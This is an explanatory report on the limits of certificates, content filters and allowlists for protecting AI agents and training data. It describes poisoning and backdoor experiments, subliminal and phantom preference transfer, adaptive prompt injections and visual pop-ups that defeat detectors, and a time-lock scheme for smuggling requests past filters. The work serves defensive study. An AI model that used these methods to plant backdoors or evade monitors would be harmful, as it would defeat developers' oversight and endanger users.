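When the router customer's agent opens the manufacturer's help page, the server sends its certificate, usually with a second one that links it to a root authority. The browser checks that the certificate names the right site, hasn't expired, and links back to a root authority in the browser's built-in list, the root store. Because anyone can copy a certificate, the server must also sign part of the exchange with its private key.

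Most sites use a domain-validated certificate. To get one from Let's Encrypt, a free and automated authority, the manufacturer's server goes through these steps:

1. The server asks Let's Encrypt for a certificate for its domain name.
2. Let's Encrypt sends back a random string for the server to publish at a particular address on the site. The owner can instead put a string in the domain's entry in the DNS, the directory that links names to servers.
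3. Let's Encrypt looks for the string from several places on the internet, which makes it harder for someone who controls one network to fake the result.
4. The server generates a pair of keys and sends the public one in a request signed with the private one.
5. Let's Encrypt records the new certificate in public logs, signs it and sends it to the server.

Nobody looks at the help page during this process. The stranger who copied the page to his own site could follow the same steps and get an equally valid certificate. In *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware*, Aas (2015) explains that a domain-validated certificate links a public key to a domain and "says nothing else about a site's content or who runs it".

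### Should authorities police content?

Josh Aas, who heads the organisation that runs Let's Encrypt, wrote that post to explain why certificate authorities make "poor content watchdogs". An authority knows little about a site's content, which can change the day after it issues the certificate. One certificate also covers every page on a site, so an authority can't use it to flag a single bad page. If a careful authority refuses a phisher, the phisher can go to a careless one. Aas also worried about censorship, because a site that can't get a certificate may be unable to operate once encryption is standard.

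Critics replied that some fraud was obvious from the site's name alone. The security company Netcraft reported in *Let's Encrypt and Comodo issue thousands of certificates for phishing* that it had blocked phishing on more than 47,500 sites with valid certificates in the first three months of 2017. Let's Encrypt and Comodo had certified 96% of them. One site's name began with the address of the bank Wells Fargo but ended in an unrelated Chilean domain. The certificate authority saw the whole name, but the company that registered the domain would have seen only the ending.

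The SSL Store's *A Call To Let's Encrypt* counted 988 Let's Encrypt certificates containing the word "PayPal", of which only four appeared to be for harmless uses. In the four years to August 2016, all other authorities combined had issued 258 that were probably for phishing. The SSL Store asked Let's Encrypt to block only that word, accepting that a longer list would hurt honest applicants because "Apple", for example, is also an ordinary word.

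Scott Helme, a security researcher, objected that such a rule would in effect give PayPal ownership of a string of letters. The rule would also be easy to avoid with a wildcard certificate, which covers every name under a domain. A phisher could get one for an innocent-looking domain and add "paypal" to the front of the name later. Let's Encrypt did not offer wildcard certificates at the time, but began to in 2018.

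Netcraft's figures also suggest that a broader name filter would refuse certificates to many honest sites. The company had a tool that scored names for deceptiveness from 0 to 10. Of the phishing sites it had blocked entirely, 49% scored above 7, but so did 4.4% of a random sample of names with domain-validated certificates. Some authorities now issue more than 10 million certificates a day. At that volume, an authority that refused every name scoring above 7 could turn away about 440,000 a day and would still miss about half the phishing sites.

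As a concession, Let's Encrypt at first refused any domain that Google had already flagged as dangerous. Netcraft pointed out that this check came too early, because a phisher usually gets the certificate before uploading the fake page. That criticism supports Aas's view that certificate authorities are badly placed to judge content. Let's Encrypt dropped the check in January 2019, saying that it could not accurately tell whether a site's content was safe. It was free to do so because, as Lynch (2017) stressed after researching the PayPal certificates, industry rules did not forbid certificates for phishing sites.

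### How many phishing sites have certificates

Phishers soon adopted HTTPS, the encrypted web connection that relies on certificates. In APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 3rd Quarter 2017*, the security company PhishLabs reported HTTPS on almost a quarter of phishing sites, up from less than 3% a year earlier. The share reached 58% in early 2019, according to PhishLabs' *More than half of phishing sites use HTTPS*, and the company later put it at 74%.

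The best recent figure comes from Çolhak, Demirkıran and colleagues (2026), in *PhiShark2026*. Between April and August 2026, they scanned 33,387 live phishing pages and retrieved certificates for 95.4% of them, compared with 98.6% of 34,115 harmless pages. They don't report how many of these certificates a browser would have accepted, so the share with valid certificates may be lower. Zscaler's *ThreatLabz phishing initial access report* (2026) similarly found that 95.2% of phishing arrived over encrypted connections.

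*TLS Certificate and Domain Feature Analysis of Phishing Domains* (Pelekoudas, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) found certificates for only 35% of 762 Danish phishing domains. However, the study used a search engine's stored records instead of visiting the sites, and those records also lacked certificates for 12% of popular domains.

If the figures from Çolhak and colleagues are about right, a certificate is almost no evidence that a page is legitimate. If 1% of the pages an agent might open are phishing pages, learning that a page has a certificate lowers the chance that it is phishing only to about 0.97%.

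The details of a certificate are only slightly more useful. Çolhak and colleagues compared sites on their own domains with pages on free hosting services, where many customers share one company's domain:

| | Own domain: phishing | Own domain: harmless | Free hosting: phishing | Free hosting: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate from Let's Encrypt | 68.0% | 38.3% | 47.4% | 52.9% |
| Certificate valid for 91 days or less | 92.8% | 61.3% | 94.1% | 88.6% |

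Let's Encrypt certificates were more common on phishing sites with their own domains, but slightly less common on phishing pages with free hosting. Nowak, Mazurczyk and Syta (2026) likewise found in *Phishing in the Noise* that certificate features depended more on whether a page used free hosting than on whether it was phishing. About 45% of the phishing pages in the *PhiShark2026* collection used free hosting. An allowlist that approves a hosting company's whole domain would admit all its customers' pages, including the phishing pages.

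A domain's age is a better clue. Among phishing sites that had their own domains of known age, 21% had domains no more than a week old, while 91.5% of the harmless sites had domains older than five years. The harmless sites came from a ranking of the top 10 million domains, so the comparison probably overstates how old harmless sites are. Pelekoudas and colleagues found that phishing domains often resembled harmless domains with few visitors.

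### Safe Browsing and the vanishing company name

Browsers do the checking that Let's Encrypt declined to do. Google Safe Browsing uses content inspection to build a blocklist. It looks for phishing and malicious software by crawling the web, collecting reports and running classifiers on what it finds, then adds dangerous addresses to the list. Browsers show a warning before opening a page whose address is on the list.

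Aas argued that browsers are better placed than certificate authorities to do this. Google and Microsoft see far more of the web, and a browser can block one page without blocking the whole site. The main weakness is delay. The SSL Store estimated that a few dozen or even a few hundred people could fall for a convincing PayPal page before Safe Browsing listed it. Phishing remains common, and APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) counted 1,069,681 attacks in three months.

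Before issuing an extended-validation certificate, an authority checks the applicant's legal identity as well as the domain name. Browsers used to show the company's name beside the address, often in green. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and got an extended-validation certificate for it. Some browsers then showed the same name for his site as for the well-known payments company. The certificate was accurate because his company did have that name.

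Google found that people didn't act more cautiously when the company name was missing. In 2019, Chrome and Firefox moved the name from the address bar to a menu. In 2023, Chrome replaced the padlock with a neutral icon because many people thought the padlock meant that a site was trustworthy.

### When an authority fails

Authorities can fail even at checking who controls a domain. This is dangerous because any authority in a root store can normally issue a certificate for any site. In 2011 an intruder broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and issued hundreds of false certificates, as Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) recounts. Someone used one of them to spy on Gmail users, mostly in Iran. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their root stores, and it went bankrupt within weeks.

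The breach led to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record certificates as authorities issue them. Hashes link the entries in each log, so the log's operator can't secretly delete one. Many browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with signed receipts from at least two logs. A domain's owner can use the logs to find false certificates, but the logs don't prevent authorities from issuing them.

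A website's owner still has to check the public logs for certificates issued without permission. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that helps devices find websites. On 18 February 2024 the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued a certificate for that address without Cloudflare's permission, and it issued 11 more by August 2025. The certificates were in the public logs, but nobody publicly reported the problem until 1 September 2025, 561 days after the first one was issued.

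Cloudflare runs a service that alerts its customers to this kind of mistake. But the service didn't send alerts for certificates that named a numerical address, and Cloudflare hadn't switched on alerts for all its own domains. It was also receiving too many notices to review by hand. Staff misjudged the first two reports of the problem that outsiders sent through its vulnerability programme.

*Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) described the certificates on a public mailing list on 3 September. Microsoft blocked them that evening, and Fina revoked the last three the next morning. Microsoft's root store had included Fina, but those of Apple, Android, Chrome and Mozilla had not. An attacker would have needed one of the private keys and a way to intercept traffic from a device that trusted Fina. Cloudflare found no evidence of such an attack. Fina said the keys had never left its control, but Cloudflare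 could not verify this.

In *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates*, Perincic reports Fina's explanation that its staff had entered the address by mistake during internal tests. He counts 13 certificates, including one for an address belonging to Oracle. All 13 were organisation-validated, so Fina should have checked the applicant's identity as well as its control of the address. One named a fictional company, "TEST D.D."

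Fina also had not been running the standard software that checks certificates for technical errors. That software could have caught some other faulty Fina certificates, such as those with spaces in a site's name. It probably would not have caught the certificates for 1.1.1.1, because that is a correctly written address and nothing in the certificate shows who controls it.

The blog Unmitigated Risk reported that Fina had only about 201 unexpired certificates and argued that Microsoft should not have been trusting it. Any allowlist can include a source that hardly anyone uses, which adds little value but can do as much damage as a popular one.

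Root stores can drop an authority that keeps breaking the rules. Browser makers now often refuse only certificates issued after a cut-off date, so that honest sites can keep using their existing ones until they expire. Cloudflare reports that Chrome and Mozilla did this to Entrust, refusing certificates issued after November 2024 because of concerns about its compliance. Chrome did the same to Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary for certificates issued after July 2025.

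### Shorter lifetimes

A certificate that was correct when issued can become wrong when the domain changes hands. Revocation is meant to fix this, but CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) calls it unreliable. Browsers can't always reach the service that lists revoked certificates, and certificate authorities don't always revoke them on time. In Mozilla Bugzilla's *Microsoft PKI Services*, Microsoft's certificate authority admits missing a five-day deadline.

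The forum, where authorities and browser makers set the rules for certificates, therefore voted to make certificates expire sooner. No member voted against the change, and five authorities abstained. The maximum lifetime fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026. According to *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025), it will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029.

Authorities will also have to check control of a domain more often. Under the old rules, an authority could issue a 398-day certificate based on a check up to 398 days old, so the check could be 796 days old when the certificate expired. From March 2029 the limits will be 47 days for the certificate and 10 days for the check, or 57 in total. These shorter limits will do little to stop phishers, since more than 90% of the phishing certificates in the *PhiShark2026* collection already lasted 91 days or less.

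### Could "safe to read" be certified?

Certificates could spread across the web because they certify so little. A program can check within seconds whether a server can publish a given string, without understanding the site. Two careful authorities should get the same answer, and it stays correct until someone else gains control of the domain, however often the site's text changes. The domain's owner can recognise an authority's mistake. Cloudflare knew the Fina certificates were wrong because it had never requested them.

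It would be much harder to certify that a page is safe for a model to read. An auditor could sign a hash of one version of the text, so that any edit would invalidate the certificate. But the auditor would still need a test for safety, and the result would depend on which model read the page and what that model could do. A hidden instruction might mislead one model and not another, or do no harm to an agent that can only write summaries. A page that passed in March might fail in June because someone had discovered a new kind of attack. Nobody could tell from the log alone that a safety certificate was false, as a domain's owner can with a certificate for the domain.

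*Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) suggests that agents could verify signed data before reasoning about it, as a safeguard against "spoofed or malicious inputs". Verification would help against forged or altered data, but not against false or malicious text that its own author signed.

A more realistic goal is to certify who wrote each part of a page. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) argues that agents need this information because they can't rely on a model's judgement for security. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that site owners already know which parts of their pages can display text from users. They could mark those parts for agents, but the marks would be much harder for an outsider to check than control of a domain. The masking paper assumes that the site's owner is honest.

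*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) proposes software that labels the trusted parts of a screen. The software hides everything at first and reveals only what its rules identify as trusted, which amounts to an allowlist for parts of a page. It hides content by default because mislabeling a user's comment as trusted can let an attacker's instruction reach the model that controls the agent, while hiding a button by mistake only makes the agent less useful.

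On the router page, such labels could keep the agent from reading the hidden line if a customer posted it, but not if it came from an employee's account.

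## Whether filters withstand attackers who adapt

No certificate can show that the text on a page is safe, so a developer who wants to use the open web has to rely partly on filters. The filters described so far did well mostly against attacks that were not designed to evade them. An attacker may find out which filter a developer uses and keep revising a text until it gets through, which security researchers call an adaptive attack. How much this matters depends on how many harmful texts a system can tolerate, and for training data that number can be very small.

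### How few misses are enough

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models and found that a poisoner needs a certain number of documents rather than a certain share of the training data. Their largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet 250 poisoned documents planted the gibberish backdoor in both.

The pattern held for other behaviours. When the researchers resumed training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, the number of poisoned documents again determined whether a trigger made it switch from English to German. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests whenever a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

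Suppose an attacker has placed 10,000 poisoned documents in a collection of a billion. A filter that catches 95% of them leaves 500, twice as many as Souly and colleagues needed to poison a model. One that catches 99% leaves 100, which was too few in their experiments. But if the better filter also flags 1% of harmless documents, it discards about 10 million of them to remove 9,900 poisoned ones.

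The attacker can respond to the better filter by planting more documents. The attacker would need to plant about 25,000 to get 250 past it, which is still only 0.0025% of the collection. This calculation assumes that the filter catches the attacker's documents at the same rate as the documents it was tested on. But an attacker with a copy of the filter can try each document on it first and plant only those that pass.

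A filter that measures how predictable a text is would probably catch the documents used for the gibberish backdoor, because each contained at least 400 random tokens. Souly and colleagues didn't try to filter them out, so 250 is the number that must survive filtering, and an attacker may have to plant more. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and they left open whether a more complex one would need more documents. They also didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In the language-switching test, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

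Hu and colleagues have since answered part of this with their command-line agent, whose backdoor survived three later stages of clean training. The backdoor's success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. The most effective poison resembled ordinary technical writing, so a filter that looks for strange text would have had little to flag. However, the researchers added the poison to data that had already been filtered, so the experiment doesn't show how much of it a filter would have removed.

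### Code that looks right

Most filters for pretraining data look for junk, such as broken code, duplicates and pages with hardly any sentences, so an attacker can get past them with poisoned text that doesn't resemble junk. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this on the output of tools that opponents of AI already use.

One of the tools, Poison Fountain, gives website owners normal-looking text and code with deliberate errors to serve to AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. Three reviewers found a defect in 66.5% of 164 samples of its code. One sample was valid code with two branches swapped, so it recorded a blank whenever there was a value to record.

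The researchers then ran Poison Fountain's code through the public cleaning steps for StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models. The steps kept 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of ordinary files from the code-sharing site GitHub. Of the reviewed samples that were kept, 65.2% were defective, nearly the same proportion as before cleaning. The steps check a program's form, such as whether a computer can parse it, but not whether the program does what it should.

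Filters removed more of Poison Fountain's prose. The share that survived was 0.1%, 13.0% or 50.8%, depending on which of three public pipelines the researchers used. Most of the losses came from a rule that requires most words to contain a letter, which technical documentation often breaks. The filters weren't reacting to the errors in the prose. The pipeline that kept 13.0% of the poisoned prose kept only 0.3% of real technical documentation.

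Formatting affected filtering even when the text was meaningless. The researchers built pages of nonsense like those some sites use to trap crawlers. The same pipeline kept 91.9% of these pages when the paragraphs ended with full stops and 16.4% when they didn't.

The researchers also tried three published poisoning attacks known to change how models behave. Poisoned examples survived filtering at rates within 6.4 percentage points of their clean counterparts, which makes the Poison Fountain result less likely to be a quirk of one tool.

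Six language models looked for the errors using the same four criteria as the human reviewers, but they agreed with the reviewers much less than the reviewers agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with the reviewers ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, while the reviewers' agreement with one another was 0.92. A developer could instead run the code and test it, but that takes far more resources than reading it and works only where somebody knows what the program should do.

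The study shows that bad material can pass filters, not that it has damaged a model. The researchers trained no models on the material and had no access to AI companies' private filters. They also assumed that Poison Fountain's code would reach the public repositories where StarCoder2's makers collect code. They found little of this material in existing web collections. In the first half of 2026, the Common Crawl archive stored 564 different documents from three such tools. In a search of 443 million documents from FineWeb, a public training collection, the researchers found one page of nonsense from a crawler trap.

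### Poison with nothing to find

A careful reader could spot the error in wrong code, but in 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described a way for a model to pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. They called the effect subliminal learning. The number lists that taught a model to speak German to Michael are a later variation on it.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains something other than numbers. A second model, the student, trains on the remaining lists and becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. Because these lists contain only numbers, no filter that checks their meaning could flag them.

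Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged, but disappeared when they retrained the whole model. With LoRA, it was strongest when the add-on was medium-sized. The effect also depended on the wording around the question. In one test, a student model trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the opening instructions matched those used in training. Without any opening instructions, the figure was 12.9%, close to the 8.9% for a model not trained on the numbers.

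Earlier experiments had also found that the trait generally failed to pass between different families of models, so an attacker would have had to know which model the developer was training. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, avoided this limit by using ordinary questions and answers in place of numbers. They had a teacher model answer 52,000 general requests, such as converting a temperature or naming the author of *Jane Eyre*. They instructed it to be brief and to favour a particular target, which was Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. They then removed every answer that seemed to refer to the target or show any liking for it.

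The remaining data looked like short, correct answers, but students from several other model families still picked up the preference. The researchers measured this by asking each student in 50 different ways to name its favourite leader, religion or country, depending on the target. Models trained on clean data almost never named the target.

Draganov and colleagues tried eleven defences on the data. The total is slightly generous, because one was a control that removed 10% of the examples at random. The others included searches for unusual words, methods that group examples by meaning, and a language model that judged each example. In the strictest version, the judge knew the target, the teacher and exactly how the attack worked. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target after training on data that had been through three of the eleven:

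| Target | 10% removed at random | Informed judge | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

With 50 questions per target, differences of a few points mean little. The judge and the word searches each flagged at most 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same rate as for harmless ones. Both types of filter did work against an older attack that relied on an odd trigger word, catching every poisoned example.

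Paraphrasing had more than the marginal effect the paper describes. In the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, it reduced mentions of Reagan from 78% to 24% and of Stalin from 59% to 22%. Another defence was a classifier trained on labelled examples of the poison itself, which a real defender would seldom have. It eliminated the preference for Stalin but not the other three.

While preparing the data, the researchers had used GPT-5.1-mini, the same model that served as the defending judge, to find and discard answers that revealed the preference. The defending judge therefore had to find what an almost identical judge had missed, which helps explain its failure. A real attacker could prepare poisoned data in the same way, so this is a fair test of an adaptive attack, but a developer with a different or stronger judge might do better.

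Some of the answers that the defending judge caught give a clue to how the trait is passed on. For the United Kingdom, the judge removed a list of easily forgotten party supplies that included the British term "bin liners". Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn during pretraining to associate subtle habits of wording with particular people and places. Many such habits, each too subtle to justify removing an example, could add up over thousands of answers.

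### Share or number

In *Phantom Transfer*, the attack's success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number, a difference from the 250-document result that matters for defence. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Both were 40% poisoned. In the main experiments, every example was poisoned. Draganov and colleagues also poisoned half the examples in a version where mentioning Reagan brought out a preference for Catholicism.

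A stranger posting pages on the open web is unlikely to be able to supply 40% of a developer's fine-tuning data. A contractor who writes the examples could easily do so, as could anyone who controls the instructions of a model whose answers the developer buys or copies. Knowing who produced the data protects against this attack better than reading the data does. Defending the same way against backdoors that need only a few hundred documents is much harder, because the developer would have to trust almost every contributor to a web-scale collection.

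Developers can also test the model after training. When the researchers questioned the models directly, another model acting as judge found something suspicious in 100% of tests on a poisoned model and 30% of tests on a clean one. This worked much less well on the version with a trigger, because that model showed its preference mainly when the trigger was present.

### Detectors under attack

Attackers who use prompt injection have an easier time adapting, since they can revise a page as often as they like and see what happens. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences in this way. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model misbehave. The original papers on most of these defences reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the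 time against most of the twelve.

Four of the twelve were detectors that classify text as safe or unsafe. The researchers used a program that proposes an injection, checks the detector's score and the agent's response, and revises the wording. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. One successful injection looked like an office policy on rescheduling meetings and led the agent to delete a file. Offices circulate similar notes, so a detector strict enough to block this one would also block many real ones.

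Other approaches did no better. Two defences use the prompt to remind the model which task the user set. They cut the success rate of a standard set of attacks to as low as 1%, but it rose above 95% once the attacks could adapt. For a model specially trained to resist injections, adaptive attacks raised the rate from 2% to 96%. More than 500 people took part in a competition and collectively broke every scenario in a selected group, while the automated search broke 69% of them.

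In an earlier study, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences on 100 attacks and got past each defence more than half the time. They added a string of text to each injection and tuned it both to make the agent obey and to keep the detector from flagging it. A trained detector that had caught 61% of the original attacks caught 1% of the tuned ones against one agent and 10% against another. A language model acting as judge caught 34% of the original attacks against the first agent and none of the tuned ones.

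Besides hiding the injection, the tuned text made the agent more likely to obey it. The more resistant agent followed the injected instructions in only 9% of the original attacks when it had no defence, but in more than half of the tuned attacks under each defence tested. However, Zhan and colleagues assumed an attacker with full access to the inner workings of both the agent and its defences. They also used agents built on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, which are far weaker than current models.

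### Pop-ups with nothing wrong in the wording

Web agents are harder to protect because the text that a filter reads may not contain what makes a page dangerous. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested agents with everyday pop-ups, such as a notice that a session has expired. The pop-up's button led to an attacker's page or started a harmful download. An attack counted as successful if the agent typed something into a fake sign-in form, granted a permission or requested the file.

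The researchers tested one agent that works only from screenshots and another that also receives a list of the page's buttons and links. For each defence, an automated attacker could try up to ten versions of a pop-up. The final versions succeeded on average 91.87% of the time against the screenshot-only agent (across 10 defence set-ups) and 91.99% of the time against the other agent (across 11).

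These averages are weaker evidence about adaptation than they seem, because the original pop-ups already succeeded 92.0% and 89.3% of the time with no defence, and most of the defences barely reduced those rates. The effect of adapting is clearest for SnapGuard, a detector that had worked against the original pop-ups. Adapting raised the success rate against it from 24.3% to 78.3% for the first agent and from 15.9% to 80.6% for the second.

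Most of the defences failed on the original pop-ups because there was little in the wording to detect. A real shop also asks customers to sign in again. The harmful part was the button's destination, which didn't appear in the screenshot. The algebra quiz posed a similar problem, with a filter and a model processing different things. Here, checking the source of the next page would tell the defender more than checking the words on this one.

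Retraining a detector that relies on wording can make it flag many harmless pop-ups. Before it was retrained on the attack pop-ups, the detector missed nearly every attack and raised a false alarm on 1.1% of harmless pop-ups. Afterwards it stopped all the attacks, but false alarms rose to 38.9% for the first agent and 76.7% for the second. The attackers probably had no chance to adapt to the retrained detector, because the starting success rates match those for the original pop-ups. The agents and attackers all used a small open model, but pages that had fooled it also succeeded between 84% and 95% of the time on average against two other models protected by the same defences.

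### What detectors still stop

Most attackers are less capable than these researchers. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are easy to install and block some careless or opportunistic attacks, and recommend using them as one part of a larger defence. The web-agent study supports this, since several of its defences reduced the success rate almost to zero against older pop-ups that openly stated the harmful instruction. Many of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the open web were also crude and copied from a few templates.

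An attacker who leaves an injection on a page for any agent to read doesn't know which filter will check it. The attackers in these studies had much better information, since they could see the detector's score, or at least its verdict, after each attempt. An operator can keep the scores secret, limit the number of attempts and investigate repeated alarms. These measures help less if the detector is publicly available, because an attacker can download a copy and practise on it unobserved.

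Detectors therefore help most when an attacker has little to gain. Someone trying to plant an advertisement in a shopping agent may give up after the first failure, but an attacker trying to take money from a company's payment agent has reason to make many more attempts, and only one needs to work.

The order of events also favours filters for training data over filters for live pages. Souly and colleagues point out that a poisoner has to choose the documents first, and the developer can then inspect the collection and the finished model with methods that may not have existed when the poisoner wrote the documents. An attacker who controls a live page, however, can change it after the operator has installed a filter. The developer's advantage is limited because it depends on the poison leaving some trace and on the developer going back to look for it.

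### An argument that some filters must fail

The experiments don't settle whether better filters could eventually stop attackers who adapt. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some models no fast filter can. They were considering harmful requests from users, but their reasoning is about text that a model receives, so it applies equally to web pages.

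The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a problem that is quick to set but slow to solve. In the standard version, the setter multiplies two large prime numbers to get *n*, chooses a starting number *r* and asks for the result of squaring it *t* times, keeping only the remainder after division by *n* at each step:

*s* = *r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

For a small example, let *n* = 7 × 11 = 77, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10. Someone who knows only 77 has to square ten times, getting 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The setter knows the two primes and can take a shortcut. She multiplies 6 by 10 (each prime minus one) to get 60, divides 2¹⁰ by 60 to get a remainder of 4, and calculates 2⁴ = 16. The shortcut is still fast with primes hundreds of digits long and billions of squarings. Cryptographers believe there is no comparably fast method for someone who doesn't know the primes, even with many computers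 working at once.

In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request with a key that can be found only by solving such a puzzle. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits. Language models use random numbers to choose among likely next words, so the attacker can generate an innocent-looking prompt by using these digits in place of the random numbers. The target model recovers the digits from the prompt's words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter without time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish this prompt from an ordinary one.

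The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles are slow to solve, that there are enough possible innocent prompts for the choice of words to encode the hidden digits, and that the filter runs significantly faster than the model and has no access to its inner workings. Ball and colleagues defend the speed assumption by asking why anyone with a filter as powerful as the model would still need the model. One answer is that the filter can do a different job. The sanitiser that Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested was a full language model, and its value came from having a narrow task. Using such a model on every page is expensive but possible.

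A larger limitation is that the target model must carry out the decoding procedure, and there is no reason to expect a model trained in the usual way to do so. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof is contrived. They reply that flaws in cryptography have often seemed contrived until someone used them, and cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network. This is a good reason not to promise that a filter will protect every possible model, but it doesn't show that filters must fail for any particular model in use. The paper's broader conclusion that filters outside a model cannot make it safe therefore applies only to guarantees of safety, and filters may still reduce risk.

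Two further theorems drop the assumption that the filter is faster than the model. In one, the attacker and the model share a secret key. In the other, the attacker uses a public key, and only the model has the matching private key. In both cases, the filter fails even if it can do much more computation than the model. An ordinary model has no such key, but a backdoored model has a similar trigger, which the attacker knows and the filter's designer may not.

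### A limit on sanitisers

A different proof concerns defences that rewrite text and pass it on. In *The Defense Trilemma* (2026), Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues show that such a defence can't do all three of these things: leave safe inputs unchanged, give similar outputs for similar inputs, and make every input safe. A computer has checked the proof.

Suppose inputs lie on a line, ordered by a harm score from 0 to 1, and are safe if they score below 0.5. The sanitiser must leave inputs at 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. If similar inputs get similar outputs, it must also leave the input at exactly 0.5 unchanged, which isn't safe. The proof assumes that the inputs form a connected space, with no gap between safe and unsafe inputs that would let the sanitiser treat the two groups differently.

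Failing on a borderline input is a minor failure. Bhatt and colleagues prove a stronger result, that clearly unsafe inputs also stay unsafe, but only if harm rises steeply enough near the boundary compared with how much the sanitiser can change. The condition about similar inputs is also hard to apply to real text, because adding "not" to an instruction changes one word but reverses the meaning, and a sanitiser can treat the two versions completely differently.

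According to one theorem, for a finite set of texts, a sanitiser that makes everything safe must sometimes turn two different inputs into the same output, and so lose information. On the router page, that loss is intended, because the page should come out as the same instructions for resetting a router with or without the hidden line. The theorem also doesn't cover defences that refuse a text, such as GitHub Next's Canary.

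## Whether trusted sources stay clean

Filters miss some texts written to evade them, so developers have good reason to prefer sources they trust. But a source judged trustworthy when it was added to an allowlist may not stay that way. Its owner may give it up, strangers may post on it, or an intruder may publish in its name.

### When a domain changes hands

Many collections of training images are too large to distribute, or contain pictures the maintainers have no right to copy. So the maintainers publish a list of web addresses with a caption for each picture, and anyone training a model downloads the pictures from the original sites. But site owners only lease their domain names. When an owner stops paying, someone else can take over the name and choose what each old address returns.

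Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that this attack would have cost about $60 a year for control of 0.01% of the pictures in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned images. That is about 41,000 pictures in the first and 75,000 in the second. Even a new list was exposed, since COYO-700M took nearly a year to assemble and some of its domains had expired by the day of its release.

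The researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten collections and logged the requests to see whether people still downloaded from these lists. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though their servers returned only an error message. They also obtained a Let's Encrypt certificate for each domain, so a browser's certificate check would not have revealed the change of owner.

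In a separate test on their own machines, the researchers replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M, and trained an image model on the result. The model then gave a chosen picture their intended wrong label 60% of the time, even though they had not changed any captions.

The researchers found no evidence that anyone had carried out such an attack. They searched for domains where both the owner and the pictures had changed. In the collection they could check most thoroughly, the only real match belonged to a domain dealer who was showing advertisements.

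Software registries have had a similar problem more recently. The owner of a package on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code, can tell npm to accept new versions from a particular GitHub repository. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) reports that more than 1,500 packages relied on repository names that their owners had abandoned. Anyone who claimed one of those names could publish to the package. GitHub now makes these links expire after 48 hours unless someone validates them, according to *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (The Hacker News, 2026).

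### Hashes and honest changes

Carlini and colleagues recommended publishing a hash of each picture next to its address. Download software can then discard any picture that no longer matches its hash, including one that a domain's new owner has swapped in. After the researchers warned the maintainers, six of the collections added hashes. The researchers also added a hash check to the most popular download tool.

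The check also rejects pictures that have changed for harmless reasons. The researchers had an original copy of one collection, which contained 3.3 million pictures in 2018. By 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. The check would therefore have discarded 1.8 million pictures, or 62% of those still available, mostly because websites had resized or re-encoded them. A looser kind of hash allows small changes, but an attacker can alter a poisoned picture until its hash matches the original's.

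Hashes also protect only the people who check them. Two older collections came with hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one verified them.

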